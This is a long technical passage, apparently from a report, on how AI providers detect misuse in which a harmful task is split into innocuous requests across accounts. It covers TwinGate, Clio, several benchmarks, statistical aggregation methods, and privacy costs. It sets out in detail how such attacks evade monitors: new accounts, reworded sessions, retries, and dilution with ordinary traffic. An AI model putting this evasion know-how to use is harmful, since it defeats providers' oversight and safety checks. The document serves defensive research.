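*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that appears to the service to come from one user. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers actually reach one party. A coalition may span several linkable groups, and one group may contain several coalitions. The monitor must identify the coalitions but observes only the groups.

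Using several keys together reduces both kinds of error. Two accounts that share a payment card and send similar requests are more likely to belong together than two that match on only one of these. As with scores, the provider can add the log-likelihood ratios if the keys are independent. Often they are not, since colleagues in one office may share a network, a company card and a subject.

### Grouping by content alone

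When accounts share no other visible trait, a monitor can group their requests only by content. The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built compares the content of each new conversation with the centres of existing clusters and opens a new cluster if none is close enough. This is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, which matters for a monitor that has to decide before the user gets an answer.

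Over two months, six testers tried to defeat successive versions of this monitor and found both kinds of grouping error. Conversations from one campaign were sometimes spread across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The team now assigns each request to a set of related clusters and keeps only the most suspicious, non-duplicate entries as evidence. During the tests, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity from other sessions built up, while a longer history within a single conversation helped only at first.

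Clustering by ordinary similarity can separate two pieces of one harmful task, because they may be about quite different subjects. *TwinGate* addresses this with two encoders, models that turn a text into an embedding. The first is frozen (training leaves it unchanged) and places texts with similar surface meanings close together. The second starts from a standard language encoder and learns from harmful tasks split into pieces to place pieces of the same task close together, even if their subjects differ.

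The training method for the second encoder is called asymmetric contrastive learning. Each batch of examples contains pieces of at least two harmful tasks, along with ordinary requests. For a harmful piece *i* with embedding *zᵢ*, the loss that training minimizes is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) · Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ].

The index *p* runs over P, the set of other pieces of the same task, and *j* runs over everything else in the batch, including those pieces. The product zᵢ·zⱼ measures similarity, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to it. The loss falls when pieces of one task move closer together and when everything else moves away from them. Ordinary requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful clusters but never pulls them towards one another. In a comparison where ordinary requests formed clusters too, performance collapsed.

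The training data also include the full harmful request from which each set of pieces came. During training, the pieces move towards the full request, and if they all end up close to it, they are also close to one another. The test traffic leaves out the full request, since a real service would not receive it.

At run time, the system takes two steps:

1. The frozen encoder looks for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, the new request gets the same decision as the old one.
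2. Otherwise, the trained encoder looks for the closest earlier request in its own space. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the new request.

The frozen encoder handles repeated questions. Many users ask the same harmless thing, and identical requests have identical embeddings, so the second step alone would treat every repeat as a match and block it. Removing the frozen encoder clearly hurt performance even on test data without duplicates, and would probably hurt it more in real traffic.

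The data comprised 3.62 million requests, including about 604,000 unrelated ordinary requests and pieces of about 250,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. All pieces of a task went into the same part of the data, so none of the test tasks were in the encoder's training data. The system blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A competing system that tracked a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate above 10%.

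At TwinGate's false-refusal rate of 0.2% per request, an ordinary user who sends 284 requests has about a 43% chance of being wrongly refused at least once, if the errors are independent.

The system treats the link between requests as the evidence of misuse. A single close match is enough to block a request, so the system hardly adds up evidence. When the researchers required two matches, the share of harmful tasks it interrupted fell from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. The tasks have only a few pieces each, so waiting for more matches lets many of them finish. Even with one match, the first block came on average at position 2.65, after one or two answers had already gone out.

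The result therefore depends on which ordinary requests were chosen. The harmful tasks came from four safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from general collections of instructions, so the harmless users in the test probably rarely asked for what the attackers needed. Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, who both worked on TwinGate, later studied the harder case in the paper on unlinkable identities.

### Two worlds with the same traffic

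Sun and colleagues prove that traffic alone cannot always reveal whether a harmful task is under way. Suppose three accounts each request a different piece of information. Each piece is harmless alone, but together they complete a harmful task. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers, or three strangers might each use their own answer for a legitimate purpose. The texts, accounts, times and all other visible details are identical in both cases.

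The proof follows the monitor's decisions one at a time. The first decision depends only on the visible traffic and perhaps a random draw, which are the same in both worlds, so the decision is the same too. The visible history before the second request is then the same, so the second decision is the same, and so on. If the monitor allows all three requests, harm results in the first world but not in the second. A monitor that blocks everything prevents the harm, but it can't distinguish the two worlds either.

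A better language model doesn't change this conclusion, because embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and draft answers are all computed from the traffic and so are also the same in both worlds. Telling the two worlds apart requires knowing where the answers go after they leave the service.

The proof shows that the two worlds can produce the same traffic, but one may still be more likely than the other. For example, three strangers will rarely share a payment card and a daily schedule. Sun and colleagues accept that such correlations can reveal who is combining answers, and in their model the monitor can use every correlation it can see. The limit matters most when an attacker's accounts have no visible traits in common.

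### Stopping attackers by refusing ordinary users

A monitor that can't distinguish an attacker's request from ordinary requests for the same thing can only stop the attacker by also refusing some ordinary users. Sun and colleagues calculate the exact tradeoff between stopping the attacker and refusing ordinary users, for an attacker who follows a fixed plan and attempts each piece once.

Suppose a task needs A, B and C, and that 10 ordinary users ask for A, 20 for B and 50 for C. The attacker needs all three, so the provider can stop the task with the fewest ordinary refusals, 10, by refusing everyone who asks for A. If it refuses all requests for A with a probability of one half, the attack succeeds half the time and an average of 5 ordinary requests are refused. No rule can stop the attack as often with fewer ordinary refusals, because the monitor has to treat the attacker's request for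 A like the other 10.

For many tasks at once, the lowest achievable rate of attack success is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of ordinary requests that the monitor refuses. Each task has a piece that the fewest ordinary users request, and D is the number of ordinary users who request that piece, summed over all tasks. The formula assumes that no request counts towards two tasks.

The group's data contains 11,393 ordinary requests for the same things that attackers need. Stopping every attack means refusing 1,998 of these requests (D), or 17.5%. If a provider refused only 1% of them, about 114, attacks would still succeed about 94% of the time.

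The trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing ordinary requests improves greatly if ordinary users come in groups the service recognizes. Suppose ordinary requests for A always come from the same long-standing customer, while the attacker's request comes from an account the service has never seen. The monitor can then refuse the first request for A from any unfamiliar group. In the most favourable arrangement Sun and colleagues tested, this rule stopped every attack and refused about 0.8% of the matching ordinary requests.

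Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. When the researchers assigned ordinary requests to groups at random, median attack success was 80% at a 1% refusal rate, and the middle 90% of cases ranged from 36% to 91%. The rule also puts the burden on new customers, since an honest one looks just like an attacker with a new account. If attackers can keep trying after a refusal, the advantage disappears, and attack success approaches 100% at any small fixed refusal rate.

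### A test on 91 tasks

To compare real monitors with these limits, Sun and colleagues built 91 computer security tasks that language models refuse as a whole but answer in parts. For each of the 365 parts, they generated ordinary requests for the same function in harmless settings and ran the answers through the same automated tests. This produced the 11,393 matched requests. A separate collection of unrelated requests, mostly from real chat logs, represented the rest of the traffic.

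The team set two caps. A monitor could refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. Its threshold came from one set of task families, and the test used others. The ten policies included one with no defence, eight practical monitors and one with perfect knowledge of which function each request asked for. The results for attacks with a single attempt show how much depends on grouping:

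| Policy | Attack success | Matched ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both caps | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of functions, one tally for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of functions, one tally per visible group | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a hypothetical reference outside the ten policies. It corresponds to a radio receiver that has the spreading code, and it stops every attack without refusing anyone. Perfect understanding of each request performs far worse. A single tally for all users combines requests from unrelated people, and a tally for each visible group splits the attacker's requests when each one comes from a new account.

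Five of the practical monitors' eight scoring methods separated requests for the relevant functions from unrelated traffic, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99. But none of the eight could separate an attacker's request from a matched ordinary one. Every generated ordinary request began with the same 162 characters, which had made some methods appear to do this almost perfectly. With that text removed, all eight had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance, so adding up their scores would achieve little or nothing.

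TwinGate and a monitor modelled on Brown and colleagues' both blocked essentially no attacks within the caps. With settings that met only the first cap, TwinGate refused 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. In its own test, it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2%, so a provider can't rely on either figure without testing on its own traffic.

The experiment's design limits how far its results apply. The tasks are synthetic, and all four monitors that used a language model as a judge used the same small 2-billion-parameter model. A stronger judge might recognize more, though the policy with perfect knowledge shows that recognition alone would not be enough. The matched requests were also designed to be the hardest cases. If a classifier still had an AUC of 0.60 against users who wanted the same functions, attack requests would differ from ordinary ones on average, and the provider could do better than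 the formula. The 0.60 in the worked example therefore needs checking against such users.

The refusal rates also apply only to users who ask for these functions. If one request in a thousand is for these functions, refusing 17.5% of those means refusing about one in 5,700 of all requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on who the users are. In computer security, many would be professionals who defend systems.

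### Evidence from outside the traffic

The traffic doesn't show which accounts share an owner, so Sun and colleagues look for remedies outside it. One is to link accounts better, using reliable identity, payment records or an account's reputation. If the provider can tell that ten accounts have one owner, the total d′ in the worked example rises from 1.9 back to 6.0.

Providers can also make new identities harder to obtain. A fee or verification step that is a minor nuisance for someone with one account is ten times the burden for someone who needs ten. It also makes a provider's refusal of a suspicious account more likely to last. Limits on the number of requests have a similar effect, because a large task then requires more accounts or more time.

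A provider can also restrict what people do with the answers. It can offer some capabilities only to approved users, or run the resulting code in a closed environment where it can observe the outcome. Neither measure requires the provider to work out who is combining answers. Sun and colleagues caution that all these mechanisms make access harder and that attackers will try to get around them. Sun and colleagues did not test any of the mechanisms, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

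### What linkage costs in privacy

Every key requires a record of past requests, and the length of that record limits how many requests the provider can add together. Suppose a misuser sends five harmful requests a day through one account and the provider keeps 30 days of history. The total then includes at most 150 harmful requests. If each has a d′ of 0.358 and the false-alarm rate is one in a million, the provider has about a 36% chance of detecting the misuse. With 60 days of history, the chance would be about 93%.

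Thirty days is a common limit. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can have their content excluded. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including for many business customers whose data it previously didn't retain. The reason given in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is that some attacks show up only across many requests. Staff can't read the records by default, and reviewers can open them only through a logged process, for example after an automated flag.

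The data retention requirement met resistance, especially from companies with strict confidentiality duties. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. In September 2026, Anthropic announced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and offered eligible customers use of the models without retention until the new system was ready.

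Under that system, automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of the stored traffic and sends alerts to the customer's staff, which Anthropic does not need to review. This works better against stolen credentials and rogue employees than against a customer that is itself the misuser. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI also receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide on enforcement. Both systems can look for patterns across one customer's sessions without the provider's staff reading them. Linking requests from different customers is likely to be harder when each customer controls its own records.

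A monitor can sometimes add up evidence across requests without keeping their text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under its no-retention agreements. A running total for an account needs only these scores and an account number. Grouping requests by content, however, requires the text or an embedding of it. A provider that has deleted the text also can't rescore old requests when a better classifier becomes available.

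Content-based monitors can work without keeping a full history. *TwinGate* merges similar old requests into one representative entry when its memory fills up. In a test with long gaps between related requests, it kept nearly all its accuracy when its memory could hold only a quarter of the traffic. Accuracy fell noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. The remaining entries are still derived from users' requests, and the paper treats keeping them indefinitely as a privacy problem.

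Stronger identity checks would reduce the need to group requests by their content, but they would take away anonymity, which some users have good reasons to want. Privacy-preserving credentials, one of the remedies Sun and colleagues list, could ease this conflict because they can prove that someone is entitled to a single account without revealing who that person is.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

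Anthropic's *Clio* system groups conversations by content and hides most of their details from analysts. A language model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private information. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and clusters them with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a set number of centres. A model then gives each cluster a title and description, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

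To protect privacy further, the system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining description that contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from such summaries, gives the example of removing clusters with fewer than 50 chats. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the raw texts, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

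These protections conflict with misuse detection, because the size rule removes the kind of cluster that a campaign run from a handful of accounts forms. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. Privacy in this mode depends on restricting access, since the output can identify users. Anthropic entirely excludes customers with no-retention agreements.

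The method works best when many conversations ask for nearly the same thing. In one case, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led investigators to a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed. In a reviewed sample, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong to their cluster. Grouping 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $49 at 2024 prices. Anthropic does not act against accounts based on clusters alone, since some members may be innocent.

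*Clio* looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. It can also miss a task whose pieces are about different subjects, because those pieces fall into different clusters. Consistent with this, TwinGate became much worse at connecting the pieces of a task when researchers replaced its trained encoder with a larger general-purpose one.

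## Combining the evidence when only a few requests carry it

The estimate of 284 requests assumed that every request in the group carried some evidence of misuse. That is rarely true, even when the provider has linked the right requests. A misuser also asks ordinary questions, many steps of a harmful task are mundane, and the owner of a stolen login may still be using it for legitimate work. Adding up all the scores is often a poor way to detect the few informative ones among many uninformative ones.

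### What dilution does to a plain sum

Suppose a share *f* of the N requests carries evidence with a given d′ and the rest carry none. The total rises by f·N·d′, while its standard deviation is still about √N, so

d′ of the total = f·d′·√N, and N = [z/(f·d′)]²,

where z is again the distance between the two quantiles, 6.03 for 90% detection at one false alarm in a million. The number of requests therefore grows as 1/f². For the classifier with an AUC of 0.60:

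| Share of requests that carry evidence | Requests needed | Harmful requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 284 | 284 |
| 50% | about 1,140 | about 570 |
| 25% | about 4,500 | about 1,140 |
| 10% | about 28,400 | about 2,840 |
| 1% | about 2.8 million | about 28,400 |

When only 10% of an account's requests are harmful, it takes ten times as many harmful requests as before to make the account equally detectable. If the account has only the original 284 harmful requests, mixed with 2,556 ordinary ones, the total's d′ is 1.9 and the chance of detection is about 0.2%.

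### Giving more weight to high scores

A sum gives an ordinary request the same weight as a harmful one. At the opposite extreme, a monitor can use only the highest score in the group. The threshold for that score has to rise with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to contain a high score by chance. Among 10,000 ordinary requests with normally distributed scores, the highest is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean about 1% of the time. A monitor can also add up the top *m* scores, which gives the highest score when *m* is 1 and the plain sum when *m* is N, the number of requests in the group. A similar method counts how many scores exceed a cut-off.

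The best way to combine the evidence depends on how many requests are informative. The next table gives the d′ that each informative request in a group of 10,000 needs for 90% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The count uses a cut-off that 1% of ordinary requests exceed.

| Informative requests | Plain sum | Count above the cut-off | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | out of reach | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
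| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 1.2 |

With 1,000 or more informative requests, the sum is clearly best, although at 1,000 the worked example's d′ of 0.36 is only just enough. With 10, the sum is useless, and the count also fails because ten extra requests are too few to stand out from the roughly 100 ordinary ones above the cut-off. With 100, the count does better than either extreme.

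*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) found the same three ranges in a related problem, testing whether any of a large number *p* of variables affects an outcome. When at least about √p variables matter, a sum-type test is close to optimal. When at most about p^(1/4) matter, a test based on the largest effects is optimal. In between, neither test is optimal, and both are sometimes powerless.

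A monitor that knew the share *f* and the strength μ (the d′ of an informative request) could use the ideal rule, which adds up

log[1 − f + f·exp(μx − μ²/2)]

over the scores *x*. With an *f* of 0.001 and a μ of 2.1, an average ordinary request contributes −0.001, a score of 4 contributes 0.4 and a score of 5 contributes 1.6. The rule thus nearly ignores most requests without discarding any. But a provider seldom knows either number, and a rule built on the wrong values can fail.

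### Higher criticism, step by step

Higher criticism tries every cut-off, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one in advance. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who was proud of getting 11 significant results at the 5% level from 250 tests, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) extended the idea from the 5% level to a range of levels.

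For a group of N requests, the method has four steps:

1. Convert each score into a p-value, the share of ordinary requests that score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. For the *i*-th smallest, p₍ᵢ₎, compare the observed share of p-values that small, i/N, with the expected share, p₍ᵢ₎. Dividing the excess by its chance variation gives √N·(i/N − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
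4. Take the largest of these values, usually over the smaller half of the p-values, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

Take 10,000 requests again, of which 100 are informative with a d′ of 2.1. On average, five possible cut-offs give these results:

| Ordinary requests above the cut-off | Cut-off in standard deviations | Count expected from ordinary use | Count with 100 informative requests | Excess in standard deviations |
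|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 500 | 563 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 100 | 140 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 10 | 26 | 5.1 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

The informative scores are centred at 2.1, but the excess peaks well above that. Donoho and Jin call this a surprise and prove that, for weak signals in large samples, the best place to look is at twice the signal's strength. Few informative requests score that high, but ordinary requests are so rare there that the informative ones stand out.

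The threshold has to allow for the search over cut-offs. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations with between 1,000 and 125,000 tests, in which the threshold was about 10 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and above 30 for 0.1%. These thresholds are so high because a single tiny p-value can dominate the result. A modified version of the statistic ignores p-values below 1/N, which lowers the two thresholds to about 4 and 5.

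In the example, the excess at the 0.1% cut-off alone is above 4 about three times in four, and the other cut-offs add further chances of detection. At the same false-alarm rate, the plain sum would detect about 41% of such groups and the maximum about 34%. Counting requests above the fixed 1% cut-off would detect about 92%, because it needs no allowance for searching over several cut-offs, but it would fail if only 10 requests were informative.

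Higher criticism tests whether a group contains any informative requests, without identifying them. Staff who review the alarm may therefore find 26 high-scoring requests and be unable to tell from the statistic which 10 or so are innocent.

### The weakest signals that any rule can detect

Yuri Ingster, and later Donoho and Jin, worked out how strong a few informative scores must be before any rule can detect them. Write the number of informative scores as N^(1−β) and the strength of each as μ = √(2r·ln N), so that a larger β means rarer signals and a larger *r* means stronger ones. For large N, reliable detection is possible only if *r* exceeds

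- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1−β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

This line is the detection boundary. Above it, the ideal rule's two error rates fall towards zero as N grows, while below it every rule ends up no better than guessing. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the line without knowing β or *r*. The maximum succeeds everywhere above the line only when β is at least 3/4. Fisher's method, a classic test that sums the logarithms of the p-values, fails throughout the range.

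Suppose that 10 requests among 10,000 are informative. Ten is the fourth root of 10,000, so β is 3/4 and *r* must exceed 1/4. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so μ must exceed √(2 × 0.25 × 9.21), or about 2.1 standard deviations. A classifier would need an AUC of about 0.94 to separate those ten requests from ordinary ones that well. The classifier with an AUC of 0.60 scores harmful requests only 0.36 standard deviations higher on average, so no way of combining its scores would find them.

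The boundary describes a limit for very large N, and detection in real groups requires a stronger signal. At exactly 2.1 standard deviations, the maximum catches only about 5% of these groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. Catching 90% requires 3.9, as the earlier table shows. Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample size becomes enormous near the boundary. A provider can use the boundary to rule out hopeless cases, but not to predict a detection rate.

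Spread-spectrum radio was one of Donoho and Jin's motivating examples. A covert transmitter may slightly raise the power in a few frequencies that change from moment to moment, and an interceptor doesn't know which ones. They modelled the interceptor's measurements, which don't follow a bell curve, and found the same boundary.

### Where the p-values come from

Higher criticism depends on accurate p-values far out in the tail, where a provider has few ordinary requests to measure. To estimate the score that one ordinary request in 10,000 exceeds from more than a handful of cases, a provider needs several hundred thousand ordinary requests. The 2014 review describes a disease-outbreak detection system with the same problem, which ranks each region's current case count against that region's past counts. A provider could likewise rank a request against past requests from users who do similar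 work.

Small errors in the assumed noise can greatly change the result. Donoho and Jin tested whether any of 3,571 genes differed between two kinds of leukaemia. With p-values from the theoretical bell curve, the chance of so large a result without a real difference was about 5 in 100,000. When they estimated it by shuffling the data, it was about 1 in 100. Both results suggest a real difference, but a provider that set its alarm by the first method could get 200 times as many false alarms as it planned for.

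According to the review, higher criticism can also perform poorly when the errors are strongly correlated, unless the analyst knows or can estimate the correlations and corrects for them. This could affect correlated scores like those of the security researcher mentioned earlier.

### Mixed rules for conversations

Some monitors combine several of these ideas without deriving the weights from a statistical model. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scores each message in a conversation by matching it against fixed text patterns. It then takes the highest score and adds a term for the share of messages with any match, another for the variety of patterns, and two bonuses.

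Ordinary messages cannot lower the first term, which is a maximum, but they do lower the second, which is the share of messages that match. That share is the same whether a conversation has three messages or a hundred, if all of them match. The rule therefore suits short conversations better than long histories of faint evidence.

### The BSD benchmark

The AUC in the worked example comes from Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built BSD to test monitors on divided tasks and described it in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). The harmful tasks are difficult questions, 50 of them in biology, that safety-trained models consistently refuse. The ordinary tasks are questions on related subjects from an existing set, WMDP, and the models almost never refuse them. A language model divided both kinds of task into smaller requests, and the classifier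 had to tell which kind each request came from.

Under this definition, the ordinary requests are about similar subjects, which makes the test harder because the classifier gains little from recognizing the subject. But they are pieces of exam questions rather than messages from real customers, which makes the test easier, and the false-positive rate in live traffic could be quite different.

Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on these requests. Training it on a fifth of the requests of both kinds raised the AUC to 0.76. A plain sum would then need about an eighth as many requests. A provider can train a classifier this way only if it already has examples of the misuse it is looking for.

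To judge users instead of single requests, the team kept a buffer of each user's highest-scoring earlier requests. A language model read the buffer together with the new request and judged whether the user was harmful. The team assumed that this monitor could read 30 requests at a time, since 30 requests of about 1,000 tokens each nearly fill a 32,000-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The simulated users each had between 10 and 400 earlier requests. Only harmful users made harmful requests, which were mixed in with ordinary ones.

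Two models did the reading:

| Model | AUC for one request | AUC for a user | d′ for one request | d′ for a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.5 |

These gains are small compared with the square-root rule, under which thirty independent harmful requests with a d′ of 1.0 each would give a total d′ of 5.5 and an AUC above 0.999. The smaller model's gain is equivalent to adding 1.3 requests, and the larger model's to adding about four.

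That comparison assumes undiluted histories, but the paper doesn't give the harmful share for the two user-level AUCs. For the smaller model, a plain sum over a history of 100 requests would produce the same d′ if about 11% of the requests were harmful. For the larger model, the share would be about 20%. Dilution could therefore explain the whole shortfall. Correlated scores or a weak reader could also explain part of it, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

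The effect of dilution is clearer in the precision, the share of flags that are correct. The team set each monitor to catch 90% of the harmful cases and varied the harmful share of requests:

| Harmful share of requests | Precision, judging single requests | Precision, using the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
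| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

(The paper also lists a "false-positive rate" for each case, but those numbers equal one minus the precision. They are the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of ordinary requests or users flagged.)

The first column falls about as fast as the shrinking share of harmful requests would predict. A classifier with a d′ of 1.0 that catches 90% of harmful requests also flags about 61% of ordinary ones, so its precision should be 14% when one request in ten is harmful and 1.5% when one in a hundred is.

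The second column barely changes, and Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that the buffer withstands dilution. The lower rows are hard to interpret that way, because with at most 400 earlier requests and a harmful share of 1 in 4,000, at least nine in ten harmful users would have no harmful request in their history. Unless this test used longer histories, something other than the buffered evidence must have kept the precision stable. Even at the monitor's best precision, more than four in five of its flags were wrong.

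### What a selection buffer keeps and loses

Keeping the highest-scoring requests is less simple than keeping the most recent ones, but it prevents harmful requests from soon dropping out of the buffer when the user also does a lot of ordinary work. This requires that harmful requests score higher on average, and how much it helps depends on the classifier that selects the requests.

Suppose a user sends 400 requests, 40 of them harmful. If the classifier has a d′ of 1.0, the 30 highest-scoring requests include about 11 harmful ones, which raises the harmful share from 10% to about 36%. With a d′ of 0.36, the top 30 include only about 5, a share of 17%. In both cases, a buffer of the top 30 leaves out most of the harmful requests. The buffer is useful only if the model that reads it extracts more information from the text of those 30 requests than their scores already provide.

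A language model can recognize that two requests fit together even when neither is suspicious alone. No rule that adds up separate scores can use this kind of evidence. But if the classifier rates both requests as ordinary, they may be left out of the buffer before the model can compare them.

### Reading a selection or the whole log

Since recent models can take in very long texts, a provider might skip the selection and give the model everything. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares the two approaches on CSTM-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026. The benchmark has two sets of 54 invented scenarios, each with one AI agent, a policy for what the agent may do, and messages from many separate sessions. In each set, 26 scenarios contain an attack, 14 are plainly ordinary, and 14 are difficult benign cases, which resemble an attack but stay within the policy.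 One kind is a long run of routine approvals that ends with another request for approval.

An attack scenario has 22 to 40 messages, of which about four on average belong to the attack. The second set contains the same scenarios with some of the attack sessions reworded, and its benign scenarios are unchanged. Three readers, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every scenario:

| Reader | Attacks found, first set | Attacks found, reworded set | False alarms, difficult benign cases |
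|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of up to 50 items | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The first reader flags a scenario if any session in it looks bad, which amounts to taking the maximum over sessions. It found every attack in the first set but also had the most false alarms, flagging 64% of the difficult benign scenarios. With about 20 sessions per scenario and independent errors, a false-flag rate of only 5% per session would produce that result.

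The third reader receives only messages that are unexpected given the agent's policy. For each policy, a language model writes examples of compliant and non-compliant messages. The selector converts the compliant ones into embeddings and measures their spread. It admits a new message if the message's embedding lies farther from their centre than 90% of them do. When the buffer is full, the selector merges two similar entries, favouring those that stand out most.

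The full log never took up more than 14.8% of the model's context window, so the second reader did not miss attacks because it ran out of room. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that the bulk of routine messages led the model to judge the whole log as routine. The best evidence for this is that in three scenarios from the first set and six from the reworded one, the model flagged a session when it read that session alone but cleared the full log that contained it.

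The limit of 50 items probably had no effect, because no attack scenario had more than 40 messages and the buffer could not overflow. The admission threshold must therefore have determined which messages were kept. The third reader also received its messages ordered by how unusual they were rather than by time, and it had different instructions. Azarafrooz lists the effect of those instructions as an open question, so the advantage may not come from the selection alone.

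The counts are also small. In the first set, reading the selection caught two attacks that reading the full log missed. In the reworded set, it caught seven that reading the full log missed, and missed one that reading the full log caught. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz says the confidence intervals are wider than most of the differences and presents the results as directional.

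All three readers used the same model, so another model might handle long logs better or worse. Azarafrooz works for the company Intrinsec AI and also tested an undisclosed commercial selector, but the paper omits those results. The two sets of scenarios are public, so other groups can repeat the comparison with their own models.

Selection adds computation that the detection figures don't include. Services save computation by reusing work on the unchanged opening of a text. This works for a log that only grows at the end, but new entries in a ranked buffer change the order, which leaves less to reuse. On average, only about 44% of the ranked entries stayed in place from one check to the next.

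### Matching the rule to the pattern of misuse

| Pattern of misuse | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests carry faint evidence, as in a bulk campaign with similar prompts | Plain sum | Loses strength in proportion to the harmful share |
| A small minority carry moderate evidence, and the provider knows roughly how many | Count above a cut-off, or the top *m* scores | Fails if the cut-off or *m* is badly wrong |
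| A small minority carry moderate evidence, and the number is unknown | Higher criticism | Needs accurate p-values and nearly independent scores |
| One or a few requests stand out clearly | Maximum | Ignores everything below the highest score |
| The requests are suspicious only in combination | Language model reading selected requests | Depends on the selection, and its errors are hard to predict |

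A provider can run two rules side by side and divide the permitted false alarms between them, so it doesn't have to guess the pattern. If the plain sum and the maximum each get half of a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate, the sum needs about 297 undiluted requests instead of 284, but the provider can also catch an account with a single glaring request that the sum would miss.

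## Setting the alarm for a stream of millions of accounts

However a provider combines the scores, it has to choose how high a total must be before it acts. The right threshold depends on how rare misuse is, how often the provider tests each account and what happens to the account after an alarm.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose a service has a billion accounts, 10,000 of them belong to misusers, and the monitor detects 90% of those. The false-positive rate then determines whether the alarms are of any use:

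| False-positive rate per account | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 9,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

Axelsson made this argument about attacks on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). His hypothetical network produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. If a detector catches every intrusive entry and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true. By comparison, catching all intrusive entries instead of 70% raises the share of true alarms only from 58% to 67% at the lower false-positive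 rate. Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

His intrusion figures were assumptions, and an AI provider also has to guess how many misusers it has, because it knows only about the ones it has found. If the service in the example had 1,000 misusers instead of 10,000, the share of true alarms at a false-alarm rate of one in a million would drop from 90% to 47%.

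### Counting every test

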